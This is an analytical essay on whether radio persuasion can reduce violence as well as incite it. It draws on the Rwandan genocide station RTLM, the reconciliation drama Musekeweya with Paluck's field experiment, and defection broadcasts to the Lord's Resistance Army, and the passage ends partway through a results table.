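# Radio that reduced violence: the Rwandan reconciliation soap opera, the broadcasts to the Lord's Resistance Army, and whether persuasion protects as well as it harms

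## The broadcasts, the conflicts behind them, and how their effects can be measured

Radio helped to incite the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, and in the years that followed other broadcasters in the region used it against violence. La Benevolencija, a Dutch organisation, produced a Rwandan soap opera about two feuding villages that reconcile. Small stations in northern Uganda appealed to fighters of the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group, to leave the bush and come home. Researchers have since tested both kinds of broadcast, and an economist has estimated how much of the killing in Rwanda a hate station caused. Their findings offer a rare chance to judge whether persuasion can protect people from violence about as well as it can drive them to it. The same question now comes up about AI systems that persuade.

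### Rwanda in 1994

In 1991 about one Rwandan in ten was Tutsi and nearly all the rest were Hutu. Tutsi had once formed the ruling elite, but from independence in 1962 Hutu politicians ran a one-party state, and repeated violence drove hundreds of thousands of Tutsi into neighbouring countries. An army of these refugees, the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), invaded from Uganda in October 1990. The two sides signed a peace agreement in August 1993. In early April 1994, before most of the agreement had been carried out, attackers shot down President Juvénal Habyarimana's jet, and within days Hutu extremists had seized the government and begun to exterminate the Tutsi. Soldiers, party militias and a great many ordinary villagers took part. Human Rights Watch's *Leave None to Tell the Story* estimates that more than half a million people, three quarters of the country's Tutsi, were killed within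 a hundred days. The killing ended in July, when the RPF defeated the Rwandan army.

Hutu hard-liners founded Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) in 1993, as the state broadcaster, Radio Rwanda, was becoming less partisan. Human Rights Watch's *Propaganda and Practice* lists two ministers, a son-in-law of the president and a vice-president of the Interahamwe militia among the founders. RTLM won its audience with lively music, gossip and phone-ins. During the genocide its announcers called Tutsi cockroaches and presented killing them as self-defence. An international tribunal later convicted the station's founders, though the political scientist Scott Straus doubts that the broadcasts directly set off most of the mobilisation. Only about 29% of households owned a radio in 1991, but newspapers barely reached the countryside, few people had television, and those without a radio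 listened in the local bar or got the news from neighbours. In *Echoes of violence* (Li, 2004), a survivor says that local Hutu sometimes listened outdoors in groups of up to 100 and planned the next day's activities from what they heard. Listening in groups meant that one set could reach many people, and that each listener could see who else was listening and how they reacted.

### Musekeweya, the reconciliation soap opera

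*Musekeweya*, "New Dawn" in Kinyarwanda, first aired in 2004 and has run for more than twenty years. Its makers wanted to do the opposite of what RTLM had done, according to New Vision's *Soap opera helps heal post-genocide wounds in Rwanda*. They also worried that hearings in the gacaca, community courts trying people accused of taking part in the genocide, were reopening old wounds. The Communication Initiative's *Musekeweya Radio Drama* describes the series as partly a support for people going through these hearings. George Weiss, founder of the producer, La Benevolencija, raised $1 million from the Dutch and Belgian foreign ministries and the United Nations and developed the script with two psychologists, Ervin Staub and Laurie Anne Pearlman. They supplied the story line and Rwandan writers wrote the episodes, as Staub explained in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Airborne Peace*.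 Oxfam's *Radio in Rwanda* puts the weekly audience at an estimated 85% of the country's radio listeners, though Oxfam is a partner of the producer.

The story takes place on two facing hills with a marsh between them. The people of Muhumuro have poor soil and resent the people of Bumanzi, because the government gave Bumanzi good land that the people of Muhumuro consider theirs. Disputes over inheritance, irrigation and intermarriage make matters worse, and leaders exploit them. Eventually an attack on Bumanzi, the more prosperous village, leaves people dead, traumatised or in flight. Meanwhile Shema and Batamuliza, a young couple from the two villages, want to marry. In *Love in the Time of Reconciliation*, a radio report from Kigali, Kavanagh likened them to Romeo and Juliet, but the scriptwriters did not give them a tragic ending. The couple start a youth coalition for peace and defy the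 leaders who want war.

In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck distinguishes the programme's attempt to influence listeners' beliefs from its attempt to influence what they think other Rwandans do and approve of. To influence beliefs, some characters teach. A wise man explains to community leaders that prejudice and violence grow out of frustrated basic needs, such as security and a positive identity, and that violence then builds up gradually where people do not think critically, voice dissent, step in as bystanders or keep up real ties with the other group. A healer tells a traumatised character that her symptoms are not madness and that talking to someone she trusts can help. The rest of the drama is meant to influence listeners' views of what other Rwandans do and approve of. Its characters farm, quote proverbs and put up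 with overbearing leaders as rural Rwandans do, but some of them still speak out.

The scripts could not name Hutu or Tutsi because the post-genocide government had effectively prohibited open discussion of ethnicity, along with any account of Rwandan history that differed from its own. Paluck notes that censors would have cut a direct mention. Avoiding real names has since become a general rule for La Benevolencija, whose *Radio dramas* states that none of its dramas features real groups or places. Most Rwandans would easily recognise the setting, according to La Benevolencija's *New dawn*, and the parallels with the years before 1994 are close. But listeners still have to apply the moral of a story about two invented villages to their own neighbours, and some may never do so.

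### The LRA and the first "come home" broadcasts

The war in northern Uganda began after Yoweri Museveni took power in 1986 at the head of a largely southern rebel force and several northern groups fought him. By 1988 most had surrendered or disbanded, and Joseph Kony united the remnants as the LRA. According to United Nations figures cited in *The Reach of Radio* (Armand, Atwell and Gomes, 2018), the LRA caused an estimated 100,000 deaths and displaced 2.5 million civilians over the whole conflict. At its height it had perhaps 3,000 members. It filled its ranks by abducting people, many of them children, whom it indoctrinated and forced to fight. Anyone broadcasting to the LRA was therefore addressing many fighters who had never chosen to join, and many who had parents at home who wanted them back.

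Uganda's Amnesty Act of 2000 offered a blanket amnesty to LRA fighters who gave up violence. Fighters and abductees still feared what would happen to them if they returned, so stations in two northern towns, Lira and Gulu, set out to reassure them. The director of Radio Wa in Lira told RFI that after the station opened in late 2001, parents began coming in to report that their children had disappeared, and the staff created a programme called *Karibu*, Swahili for "welcome". In Gulu, John "Lacambel" Oryema presented *Dwog Paco* ("Come Back Home") on Mega FM. Invisible Children, an American charity that campaigned against the LRA, dates his appeals to the group from 2001, while The Christian Science Monitor's *The power of radio helps to end Uganda's long war* dates the show's launch to December 2003.

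On these programmes, parents promised to welcome and forgive their sons and daughters, and former fighters came on air to show that they were alive, healthy and free. Kenneth Banya, a former LRA commander, told the Monitor that he knew it was safe to come out once he had heard old comrades speaking. *Dwog Paco* was the favourite programme of the 26 former commanders whom two peace organisations interviewed in 2005, according to a summary in The Communication Initiative's *Coming Home*. Such broadcasts urge fighters to leave an armed group and tell them how, which practitioners call defection messaging. A returnee is a fighter or abducted person who leaves the group and goes back to civilian life.

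The broadcasts stopped in 2006, when the government and the LRA agreed a ceasefire at peace talks in Juba. The talks collapsed in 2008, and the armies of Uganda, DR Congo and South Sudan, with American support, then attacked the LRA's camps in northern DR Congo. The LRA took revenge on local communities and scattered in small bands across north-eastern DR Congo, the east of the Central African Republic and the west of South Sudan. Radio was the only way left to talk to them. Invisible Children and the United Nations mission in DR Congo helped build new stations and enlarge existing ones. Radio Zereda, in the Central African Republic, had been broadcasting with a car battery and the frame of an umbrella, but by 2011 its signal reached almost 200 km. The participating stations eventually covered close to 300,000 square kilometres.

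Armand and colleagues studied this later campaign, from 2008 to 2015. Records of what the Ugandan stations broadcast before 2008 are too incomplete for a similar study, so the best numbers on "come home" radio come from a later period and a different place than the first broadcasts.

### Beliefs, norms and experiments

A personal belief is what someone privately holds to be true. A driver may believe, for example, that going ten kilometres an hour over the limit does no harm. A perceived social norm is what someone thinks others in the community do (a descriptive norm) or think people should do (a prescriptive norm). The driver may assume that everybody speeds on this road, but also that his passengers disapprove of speeding. He may slow down because he thinks they disapprove, even if he still believes that speeding does no harm.

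Paluck measured beliefs and perceived norms separately by asking people how far they agreed with different statements. "Mass violence comes about suddenly" measured a belief, and "There is mistrust in my community" measured a perceived norm. Two statements concerned marriage. One, that marriage between people of different regions, religions or ethnic groups contributes to peace, measured a belief. The other, that respondents advise their children to marry only within their own group, she counted as a norm. That statement is about the respondent's own conduct, so the distinction between belief and norm is less clear in the questionnaire than in the definitions.

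In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign people or communities to a treatment in their ordinary surroundings, then compare outcomes across the groups. Random assignment matters here because people who choose to follow a drama about reconciliation were probably more conciliatory to begin with. Paluck paired similar communities and randomly chose which community in each pair would hear *Musekeweya* and which would hear a soap opera about health.

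Researchers could not have randomly assigned exposure to RTLM. In such cases they look for a natural experiment, in which they treat variation that nobody assigned as if it were random. For example, if a burst pipe closes one of two similar swimming pools for a year, researchers studying how swimming affects fitness can compare the children who live near it with those who live near the other pool.

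### How hills make a natural experiment

Studies of radio usually rely on hills to create chance differences in reception. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott 2014) gives the clearest account of the method. Comparing Rwandan villages that could receive RTLM with villages that could not would be misleading, because the station's founders chose where to broadcast from. They put their main transmitter on Mount Muhe in the north-west, where leading Hutu extremists had their political base and relatively few Tutsi lived. Villages with good reception therefore differed from the others before the broadcasts began.

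An FM signal weakens with the square of the distance from the mast, and high ground in between can block it. From the position and power of RTLM's two transmitters and a digital map of the terrain, Yanagizawa-Drott computed the signal for every 90-metre square of the country, and from that the share of each village with reception. He then estimated an equation of this form:

log(*h*) = *β* × *r* + controls + commune effect + error

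Here *h* is the number of people later prosecuted for violence in a village during the genocide (plus one, since zero has no logarithm), and *r* is the share of the village that could receive RTLM. The controls include the village's distance to the nearest transmitter, its altitude and how hilly the village itself is. The commune effect accounts for whatever neighbouring villages in the same administrative district have in common. The remaining variation in *r* is mostly due to chance. For example, two villages in one commune may be equally high and equally far from the transmitter, but a ridge blocks the signal to one of them. The coefficient *β* measures the proportional increase in participation in violence where the signal got through.

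The method assumes that the ridge is related to violence only through its effect on radio reception. Yanagizawa-Drott found no significant relationship between this leftover variation in reception and other characteristics of the villages. That supports the assumption but cannot rule out differences that nobody recorded.

Armand and colleagues divided the LRA's territory into squares of about 14 km by 14 km and followed each one from year to year as stations opened or improved their antennas. They could therefore compare each square with its own past as well as with squares where hills blocked the signal, so a place that had always been dangerous could not distort the result. As a further test, they placed imaginary stations on the map at random and found that "exposure" to these had no effect on the conflict.

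Neither study could measure who tuned in, only where the broadcasts could be received. People could also pass on what they heard to places where hills blocked the signal. Yanagizawa-Drott dealt with this by also measuring reception in neighbouring villages. LRA bands moved about and could carry what they had heard into grid squares without a signal. This kind of spread would tend to make a broadcast's effect look smaller than it was.

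The studies also counted very different things.

| Study | Broadcast | Source of comparison | What the researchers measured | Violence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paluck | *Musekeweya*, Rwanda, 2004–2005 | Random assignment of communities | Personal beliefs, perceived social norms, behaviour in small groups | No |
| Armand and colleagues | Defection messaging to the LRA, 2008–2015 | Terrain, and change over time | Returnees, deaths, attacks on civilians, clashes, abductions, looting | Yes |
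| Yanagizawa-Drott | RTLM, Rwanda, 1994 | Terrain | People prosecuted for genocide crimes | Yes |

Of the two protective broadcasts, only defection messaging has a study that measured violence. The published version, *The Reach of Radio* (Armand, Atwell and Gomes, 2020), reports more defections and fewer deaths where the messages were stronger. Most of the data come from the LRA Crisis Tracker, which is a concern because Invisible Children helped to create the tracker and also to expand the stations. The results held up with other data sources, which eases that concern.

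Paluck observed how villagers, ten years after the genocide, discussed sharing a portable stereo and paying for its batteries. She did not measure violence. People who have learned to disagree openly in such discussions might also stand up to the next campaign of incitement, but her experiment could not show whether they would.

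## Four views on whether persuasion protects as well as it harms

Most researchers who studied these broadcasts wanted to explain a single one, and few set out to compare radio's power to protect with its power to harm. Persuasion protects if it lowers the violence its audience commits or supports, and harms if it raises that violence. Four possible views are that radio protects about as well as it harms, that it harms more effectively, that it has little effect either way, and that its effect depends on whether listeners can act on what they hear.

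### Symmetry: the same channel runs both ways

Symmetry is the claim that persuasion of the same quality and reach can reduce violence about as much as it can increase it. If radio influences people mainly by showing them what others do and approve of, nothing in this process favours killing over restraint. A man who hears that his neighbours are joining the patrols, and that the authorities approve, may join too. If he hears that his neighbours are sheltering a family, he may feel able to do the same.

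Paluck comes closest to this position. Scholars of the Rwandan genocide had concluded that many killers did not act out of personal prejudice, and that authorities, peers and the media had made killing seem appropriate and necessary. Her soap opera experiment found that radio influenced perceived norms more than beliefs. From this she suggested that normative pressure, through the media and other sources, "can promote or restrain ethnic violence". She did not say that it does both equally well, and no other researcher discussed here defends that stronger claim.

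RTLM itself provides some evidence for symmetry. *Rwandan Genocide and the International Law of Radio Jamming* (Metzl, 1997) mentions two men whom the station helped to save. One was a journalist it had denounced, who rang repeatedly to beg for a retraction, got one, and lived. The other was a car mechanic, whose captors let him go after RTLM called for his release. The station could therefore call off an attack as well as prompt one, but it could do so because the killers accepted its authority. They would hardly have listened to a station that preached peace. A broadcaster trying to protect people may need as much authority with the killers as RTLM had, which is much harder to get than an equally powerful transmitter.

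Paluck also suggests that campaigns to change norms may work best when they reinforce ideas that are already popular. Rwandans spoke with pride of sharing beer from the same straw and of helping to carry a sick neighbour down the mountain on a stretcher, so a drama about cooperation could build on these customs, just as RTLM could build on fear of an invading army. Persuasion would protect as well as it harms in general only if peacemakers could find useful customs about as easily as inciters find fears and grievances.

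### Harm has the advantage

A small group of armed men can kill their Tutsi neighbours, so leaders planning a genocide need little from the majority except that it does not resist. Keeping those neighbours safe, however, requires restraint from nearly everyone who might attack them. In *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict*, Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton (2024) found that violence was more likely to begin at once in areas that RTLM reached, but that coverage had no significant link to how many people took part. They suggest that the broadcasts helped to create a critical mass of people who started the killing locally.

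Fear may also spread more easily than trust. A villager who hears in wartime that his neighbours are about to attack has no easy way to check. Suppose he considers the death of his own family, which might follow if he ignores a true warning, fifty times worse than a needless attack on his neighbours. He then has reason to attack even if he thinks there is only a one-in-forty chance that the warning is true. To dissuade him, a broadcaster has to make him almost certain that the neighbours are peaceful. Even if the broadcaster succeeds for years, a week of failure can lead to deaths that later broadcasts can't reverse.

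No author makes this whole argument about broadcasting. The broadest support for it comes from psychology. In *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) reviewed research on subjects from money to marriage and concluded that bad events have stronger effects on people than comparable good ones, meaning effects that are larger, more consistent, more varied or longer lasting. Losing $50 upsets people more than gaining $50 pleases them. A bad day tends to lower well-being the next day, while a good day has no noticeable effect on the next. Living close together makes people more likely to become friends, but it increases their chances of becoming enemies even more. The reviewers' explanation is that missing an opportunity may lead to regret, but ignoring a danger even once may be fatal. In a later interview, the British Psychological Society's *Life is mostly good,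 despite the greater power of bad things*, one of them recalled searching hard for genuine exceptions and finding none.

But Baumeister and colleagues also accept that many good events can outweigh one bad event. RTLM was on the air for about a year, and *Musekeweya* has run for more than twenty years. Even if each hateful broadcast has more effect than each conciliatory one, peacemakers might make up the difference by broadcasting for longer, if they have the time.

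The philosopher Corns (2018), in *Rethinking the Negativity Bias*, argues that psychologists should give up the principle because "stronger" covers too many different things. Baumeister and colleagues count both slower and faster processing of bad information as signs of its strength. A fair test needs a good event and a bad event of equal size, and without an agreed measure of size, a larger effect may only mean that the bad event was bigger. Comparing broadcasts raises the same difficulty, since it is hard to say how many episodes of a soap opera are equivalent to one announcement of a man's name and hiding place.

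Reacting strongly to bad news is also different from doing bad things, and frightening news can keep people safe. Scott Ross, who wrote a master's thesis largely about radio in the LRA conflict, notes in *Hate Radio* (2014) that stations there warn civilians of coming attacks as well as urging fighters to lay down their arms. If people pay more attention to threats, they should pay more attention to these warnings too.

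### The argument for jamming

In May 1994 the U.S. Committee for Refugees, an advocacy group, urged Washington to jam RTLM by transmitting signals that would make its broadcasts unintelligible. Prudence Bushnell, a senior State Department official, pressed for jamming inside the government. According to The Nation, government lawyers told her it was illegal, and the Pentagon objected that Rwanda's hills would weaken the signal and that the only suitable aircraft cost $8,500 an hour. The United States did not jam the station. Metzl, a former United Nations human rights officer, later questioned whether Washington should still interpret the law as it had in the Cold War, when the Soviet Union was jamming Western stations.

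If peace radio could cancel out hate radio, the United States could have set up a rival station as an alternative to jamming. Jamming is more attractive if a reply would be too weak or too slow, and a reply in Rwanda would almost certainly have been too slow. Most of the killing took place in April, and no soap opera could have changed listeners' views of their neighbours in a few weeks.

Still, one can favour jamming without believing that harmful persuasion is generally stronger than protective persuasion. If the two are equally strong, silencing a hate station does as much good as adding a peace station of the same size. The advocates of jamming also believed that radio could protect. Weeks before the genocide, Bushnell spoke on the radio in Burundi, where there was sporadic violence, and the next day a woman thanked her because nobody had been killed that night. Bushnell now thinks she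 was naive to conclude that she could stop a genocide. Metzl wanted an independent United Nations unit that would broadcast peace messages as well as jam hateful ones (discussed in Zehle, 2004).

### Radio does little either way

Straus told The Nation that jamming RTLM might have delayed the violence, "but it wouldn't have changed the outcome". In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus objects to popular accounts in which a station fills its listeners with hatred and they go out and kill. Researchers who study elections largely abandoned that model after decades of finding much weaker effects. In Rwanda, the killing spread to places that RTLM probably did not reach, and most of it happened before the station's most extreme broadcasts. When Straus surveyed convicted killers, none named radio as the main reason for taking part. Most said that an official, a local notable or a group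 of violent men had recruited them in person.

In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018), Gordon Danning, then at an American free-speech organisation, questions the best evidence on the other side, Yanagizawa-Drott's comparison of villages with good and bad reception. He argues that many Rwandans may have listened to the station away from home or heard about its broadcasts from others. Farmers in Zambia and Kenya took radios to work, and Rwandan farmers mostly worked on slopes, where reception is better. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then came down and told people what he had heard. Danning also found that adding reception to Yanagizawa-Drott's model did not make its predictions of violence more accurate.

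Danning's argument leaves the size of RTLM's effect uncertain but does not show that it was small, since the kind of listening he describes could also hide a large effect. He accepts that the station probably contributed to some killings. Straus thinks its effect was marginal but real. Straus looked only at the months of the genocide, so he cannot say how far earlier broadcasts had prepared people for it.

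For this view to hold in both directions, peace broadcasts must also have weak effects. Paluck's study fits, since her listeners mostly kept their old beliefs. Other evidence was scarce when she wrote, and she found only ten earlier field experiments on media and prejudice, all using television programmes shown to North American children in classrooms. No author combines doubts about hate radio and peace radio into a single theory, though part of Straus's case would apply to both. If research on elections makes large effects of hate radio implausible, it should make large effects of peace radio implausible too. His evidence on RTLM's range and timing applies only to that station. The strongest evidence against this view is Armand and colleagues' finding that "come home" broadcasts reduced deaths.

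### Circumstances decide

People often bring up RTLM when they hear about Ross's research, and he replies that radio can help incite violence only where others have already laid the foundations. In *Demobilization as Defection, and Other Thoughts on Blurring Categories in Conflict*, Ross also describes what must be in place before an LRA fighter can act on a call to come home. The fighter needs to expect a pardon and know where to surrender. The villagers there must be willing to direct him to a reception centre and not attack him, so Invisible Children and local groups visit communities beforehand to explain why surrenders matter. The village also needs protection, because when fighters hear on the radio where to go, the LRA also learns which villages to punish.

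Any of these arrangements can fail, and the safety that a broadcaster promises depends on soldiers, judges and villagers. One Congolese man told Ross that he supported the amnesty and cited Christian forgiveness, but Ross's research assistant had heard him talk of killing the next LRA fighter who came through town. Another man said that some locals believed the broadcasts were coded messages that the Ugandan army and the LRA used to coordinate attacks on civilians. Dominic Ongwen, an LRA commander who surrendered in 2015, recorded a message urging his men to follow him, but he received no amnesty and went on trial in The Hague.

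Ross comes close to the view but doesn't fully argue for it, because he never tests whether the same messages would fail without this support. Armand told the American Economic Association that much of this messaging tries to change how fighters feel, so the broadcasts did more than give practical information. A fighter who has known for years that he could leave may finally do so because he hears his mother's voice.

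Straus's account of Rwanda fits this view at least as well as it fits the view that radio is weak. He attributes the genocide mainly to a civil war after the president's assassination, a state that could mobilise people in every locality, and a long history of ethnic categories. In that setting, RTLM helped the hard-liners by showing everyone that the hard-liners were in charge. The political scientist Benjamin Valentino told The Nation that genocide is rare even in countries with many of the risk factors, and that it happens when leaders choose it as a policy.

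*Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), a post on the political science blog Good Authority, notes that Yanagizawa-Drott's research cannot disprove Straus on this point, because it compared only villages in the same country during the same war. The comparison may show how much difference a radio signal made in Rwanda in 1994, but not what effect RTLM would have had in a country at peace.

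Supporters of this view can explain any broadcast's success or failure afterwards by saying that the circumstances were right or wrong. The view is therefore worth testing only if they say in advance which circumstances matter, such as a credible amnesty or a safe place to surrender.

### Where the views part

Four questions about the broadcasts divide these views.

| Question | Symmetry | Harm has the advantage | Radio does little | Circumstances decide |
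|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the broadcasts change behaviour? | Yes, in both directions | Yes for incitement, less so for protection | Only at the margins | Yes, where listeners could act on them |
| Do the results recur elsewhere? | Good peace programmes succeed about as often as hate programmes | Incitement succeeds in many places, protection in few | Impressive results shrink when researchers repeat the test | Success depends on amnesties, armies and states more than on the programme |
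| How do the sizes compare? | About equal for the same reach | Harm is larger | Both are small | There is no fixed ratio |
| What did each message depend on? | The same things, such as reach and trust in the speaker | Incitement on a few willing people, protection on nearly everyone | Mainly on events off the air, such as recruitment in person or military pressure | Each on its own support, such as a pardon or a state that organises killing |

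Paluck did not measure violence, so her experiment can only partly answer the question about behaviour. A change in how villagers talked and cooperated would be evidence against the idea that radio has little effect, but it would not show that a soap opera can prevent killing.

Comparing the sizes of the effects will not by itself show whether persuasion protects as well as it harms. If RTLM had a larger effect than the protective broadcasts, that could be because harm is easier to spread or because RTLM had a government and its militias on its side. "Come home" radio also had powerful support, from several armies and an amnesty, so a large effect there would fit both symmetry and the view that circumstances decide. Broadcasts without such support would provide better evidence. A peace broadcast that reduced violence would then favor symmetry, while a hate station that caused killings would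 favor the view that harm has the advantage.

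## The Rwandan soap opera experiment: perceived norms changed, most beliefs did not

*Musekeweya* had no army or amnesty behind it, so any effect had to come from the story and from hearing it with other people. This makes it a more direct test of persuasion than the "come home" broadcasts, although Paluck measured only norms, beliefs and behaviour in small groups. She contacted La Benevolencija in 2003, before the series went on air, and later proposed an experiment that would follow listeners through the show's first year.

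The experiment led to two articles. Paluck's solo article covers 12 communities and 480 adults. Paluck and Green (2009), in *Deference, Dissent, and Dispute Resolution*, add two prisons that held people jailed for the genocide, which brings the total to 14 sites and 556 people. The researchers had visited the prisons at La Benevolencija's request, but Yale's ethics board did not let them use the results in academic work because the prison authorities could exclude some inmates. Harvard's board later gave permission. The two articles share most of their data, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

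### A year of monthly listening

Eight of Paluck's 12 communities came from the general population, two from each of four regions. Two more consisted of genocide survivors, mostly Tutsi, and two of Twa, a minority of about 1% of Rwandans. Before the random draw, Paluck paired communities that were similar in characteristics such as schooling and housing quality. Paired villages were too far apart to share a market, so talk about the programme was less likely to spread between them. In each community she randomly selected 40 adults from official lists, at most one per family. About half of the participants had fled their homes during the violence, and 69% had lost at least one relative in 1994.

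Once a month, Rwandan research assistants visited and played that month's four 20-minute episodes on a portable stereo. People gathered where they usually listened to the radio and shared local drinks that the researchers had bought. About 36 of the 40 participants came to a typical session. The assistants sat with them but did not start or steer any discussion.

The other half of the communities met in the same way to hear *Urunana* ("Hand in Hand"), a soap opera about reproductive health and AIDS. Because both groups met every month for a year, the meetings themselves could not explain a difference between them. The two dramas were similar as entertainment, and about a quarter of the episodes of each featured a love story. But characters spoke out against peers or authorities in 56% of *Musekeweya*'s episodes and in none of *Urunana*'s.

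*Musekeweya* was on national radio, so the health groups could easily have heard it. Paluck asked them not to listen for a year and promised them the whole series on cassette afterwards. The programme had no established following yet, and three others competed with it in the same slot. Halfway through the year, the assistants casually mentioned *Musekeweya* to the health groups, whose members seemed not to know its main characters. Some of them probably listened anyway, but that would have made the two groups more alike and the programme's effect look smaller than it was.

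### What moved and what did not

At the end of the year a larger team spent three days in each community. They read out statements to each participant in private, and the participant pointed to one of four circles, the smallest for strong disagreement and the largest for strong agreement.

Paluck estimated the programme's effect on each answer in probits. A probit model treats agreement as a hidden leaning that follows a bell curve across people, and one probit is one standard deviation on that curve. A shift of a given size changes the chance of agreement most when that chance is near 50%. For example, a shift of 0.26 probits raises a 50% chance of strong agreement to 60%, but a 90% chance only to 94%.

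In the table below, a plus sign means *Musekeweya*'s listeners were closer to the programme's message than the health groups were. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the programme had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Statement or scale | Paluck's category | Shift in probits | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
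| Mass violence grows out of small acts | Belief | +0.04 | 0.85 |
| Mass violence does not come suddenly | Belief | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Bystanders share responsibility | Belief | −0.01 | 0.38 |
| Marriage between groups contributes to peace | Belief | −0.12 | 0.47 |
| Traumatised people are not "crazy" | Belief | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Perpetrators can be traumatised too | Belief | +0.08 | 0.62 |
| Recovery from trauma is possible | Belief | −0.15 | 0.05 |
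| I do not tell my children to marry within the group | Norm | +0.28 | 0.01 |
| It is not naive to trust | Norm | +0.14 | 0.04 |
| There is no mistrust in my community | Norm | +0.10 | 0.52 |
| We should speak up when we disagree | Norm | +0.29 | 0.01 |
| I should talk about painful experiences | Norm | +0.22 | 0.04 |
| Empathy for other Rwandans | Empathy | +0.17 | 0.04 |

The clearest changes concerned marriage and dissent. After a year of *Musekeweya*, someone with a 50% chance of advising their children to marry within the group would have had about a 40% chance. Paluck and Green estimated the effect on dissent at 0.26 to 0.29 probits, enough to raise the chance of strongly agreeing that one should speak up from, for example, 30% to about 40%. The changes in trust and empathy were smaller. On the four-point scale, average agreement that it is naive to trust was 1.81 among *Musekeweya*'s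 listeners and 2.01 in the health groups. Average empathy for prisoners, survivors, the poor and political leaders was 3.52 among *Musekeweya*'s listeners and 3.41 in the health groups.

None of the seven beliefs moved significantly towards the programme's message, and one moved away from it. *Musekeweya*'s listeners were less likely than the health groups to believe that traumatised people can recover. In group discussions, they blamed violence on "evil people" in 17.4% of comments, against 4.9% in the health groups, although the programme taught that ordinary people become violent through ordinary psychological processes. According to The Communication Initiative's *La Benevolencija Reconciliation Radio Project*, the evaluation report on the first year also found that listeners knew no more about the theories behind the programme than people who had not heard it.

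Paluck suggests that people resist messages about things they know from experience. Many participants rejected the idea that violence builds gradually, because in 1994 it had surprised them. One said "it fell upon us like a sudden rain". Those who denied that bystanders share responsibility often recalled standing unarmed and helpless before a group of killers.

Some beliefs also had little room to change. In the health groups, agreement that intermarriage helps bring peace already averaged 3.65 out of 4, and agreement that violence grows from small acts averaged 3.62 in both groups. But this doesn't explain all the null results. Agreement that mass violence comes suddenly averaged about 2.8 in both groups, so the programme had plenty of room to lower it.

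Listeners to the health programme were more likely than *Musekeweya*'s listeners to say that every pregnant woman should be tested for AIDS, which suggests that *Musekeweya* had not simply made its audience more agreeable. Paluck classifies that statement as a norm, and beliefs about AIDS did not differ significantly between the groups. The effect on this norm was 0.56 probits, the largest in the study, but it raised agreement by only about one percentage point because nearly everybody already agreed.

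### What people said in front of their neighbours

In private, 80% of participants agreed that there was mistrust in their community, whichever programme they had heard. The researchers then asked the question again in single-sex groups of ten, where admitting to mistrust meant publicly contradicting the government's official line of "unity and reconciliation". Outside the survivor communities, more than 60% of the comments in the groups that heard the health programme were denials of mistrust, compared with fewer than 20% in the groups that heard *Musekeweya*. There were only nine denials in the health groups and one in the *Musekeweya* groups. No survivor denied mistrust in either condition, perhaps because the government gives survivors more freedom to talk about the consequences of the genocide.

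The groups also talked differently about solutions. Most people in both conditions thought their community could rebuild trust. According to The Communication Initiative's *Impact Data*, 39% of the reconciliation groups' responses mentioned socialising and sharing with others, compared with 13% in the health groups. The health groups more often mentioned government policies, such as awareness campaigns and bans on "divisionism" (28% against 4%). In the reconciliation groups, 27% of comments on marriage described a mixed couple as an example that could change families and communities, compared with 5.7% in the health groups. Some health groups, but no reconciliation groups, described marriage as a private choice that changes only the couple.

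In another exercise, participants listened to an unfinished radio scene and acted out the ending. In the scene, refugees from a famine approach a poor village, where two villagers want to keep them out by force and a third wants to welcome them. The participants acted enthusiastically. During a practice scene, one group of women argued so convincingly that a soldier on patrol came to investigate, and Paluck had to persuade him to leave.

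Every group decided to welcome the refugees, but they disagreed about who should feed them. Paluck and Green write that the reconciliation groups never turned to the government or to aid organisations, while 16 of the health groups' 21 comments on the matter did. J-PAL's *Using Media to Change Norms and Behaviors in Post-Genocide Rwanda* repeats this claim. However, the site-by-site counts in Paluck and Green's accepted manuscript contradict it, listing eight appeals for government aid in the reconciliation groups (four in the prison and four among survivors) and six in the health groups. The reconciliation groups did offer local help more often, 15 times to the health groups' 4. The role-plays therefore suggest that *Musekeweya* made people more willing to help with their own means, but not that it made them stop looking to the government.

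Listeners did not become more willing to associate with members of other groups. The researchers asked about greeting someone from a different region, religion or ethnic group, working with them, sharing beer or food, and letting one's child marry one of theirs. On a four-point scale of willingness, *Musekeweya*'s listeners scored 0.03 lower, a difference well within chance. The test was demanding because the questionnaire specified a person who had harmed someone from the respondent's own group. Results also varied, leaning in the programme's favour in four of the seven pairs but strongly against it in the Twa pair.

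Attitudes to dissent and marriage changed, but the experiment found no effect on attitudes towards people on the other side. Later accounts often leave out this second result or get it wrong. Bilali (2014), who had helped to oversee the psychological content of the series, lists "less social distance" among its effects in *Between Fiction and Reality in Post-Genocide Rwanda*, citing the two articles. Staub, who helped design the series, reports in *The Challenging Road to Reconciliation in Rwanda* that evaluations of the drama and of earlier workshops found more positive attitudes towards the other group. La Benevolencija's *Our Impact* mentions "measurable changes in attitudes and behavior".

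### Who should keep the stereo?

The best evidence on behaviour comes from a test that participants did not know was taking place. At the end of the third day, the researchers held a goodbye party and gave the group one portable stereo and the year's episodes of *Musekeweya* on 14 cassettes. They suggested that the group decide together how to share the stereo and pay for its batteries. The decision mattered because a stereo was valuable. Two researchers at the back took notes while pretending to finish the day's paperwork.

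In the health groups, the first speaker often proposed handing everything to the local authority, the others agreed, and the discussion ended. In the reconciliation groups, somebody usually objected. They might suggest that the group take charge of the stereo together or elect a member to look after it. Some pointed out that they had been meeting to listen all year and could continue.

The researchers counted the dissenting opinions that followed the first proposal and the positive comments about the group's ability to cooperate. Paluck published the counts for pairs A to F, and Paluck and Green added those for the prisons. In each cell, the health group comes first and the reconciliation group second.

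| Pair | Dissenting opinions | Cooperative comments | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (general population) | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 1, 3 |
| B (general population) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| C (general population) | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 4 |
| D (general population) | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| E (Twa) | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
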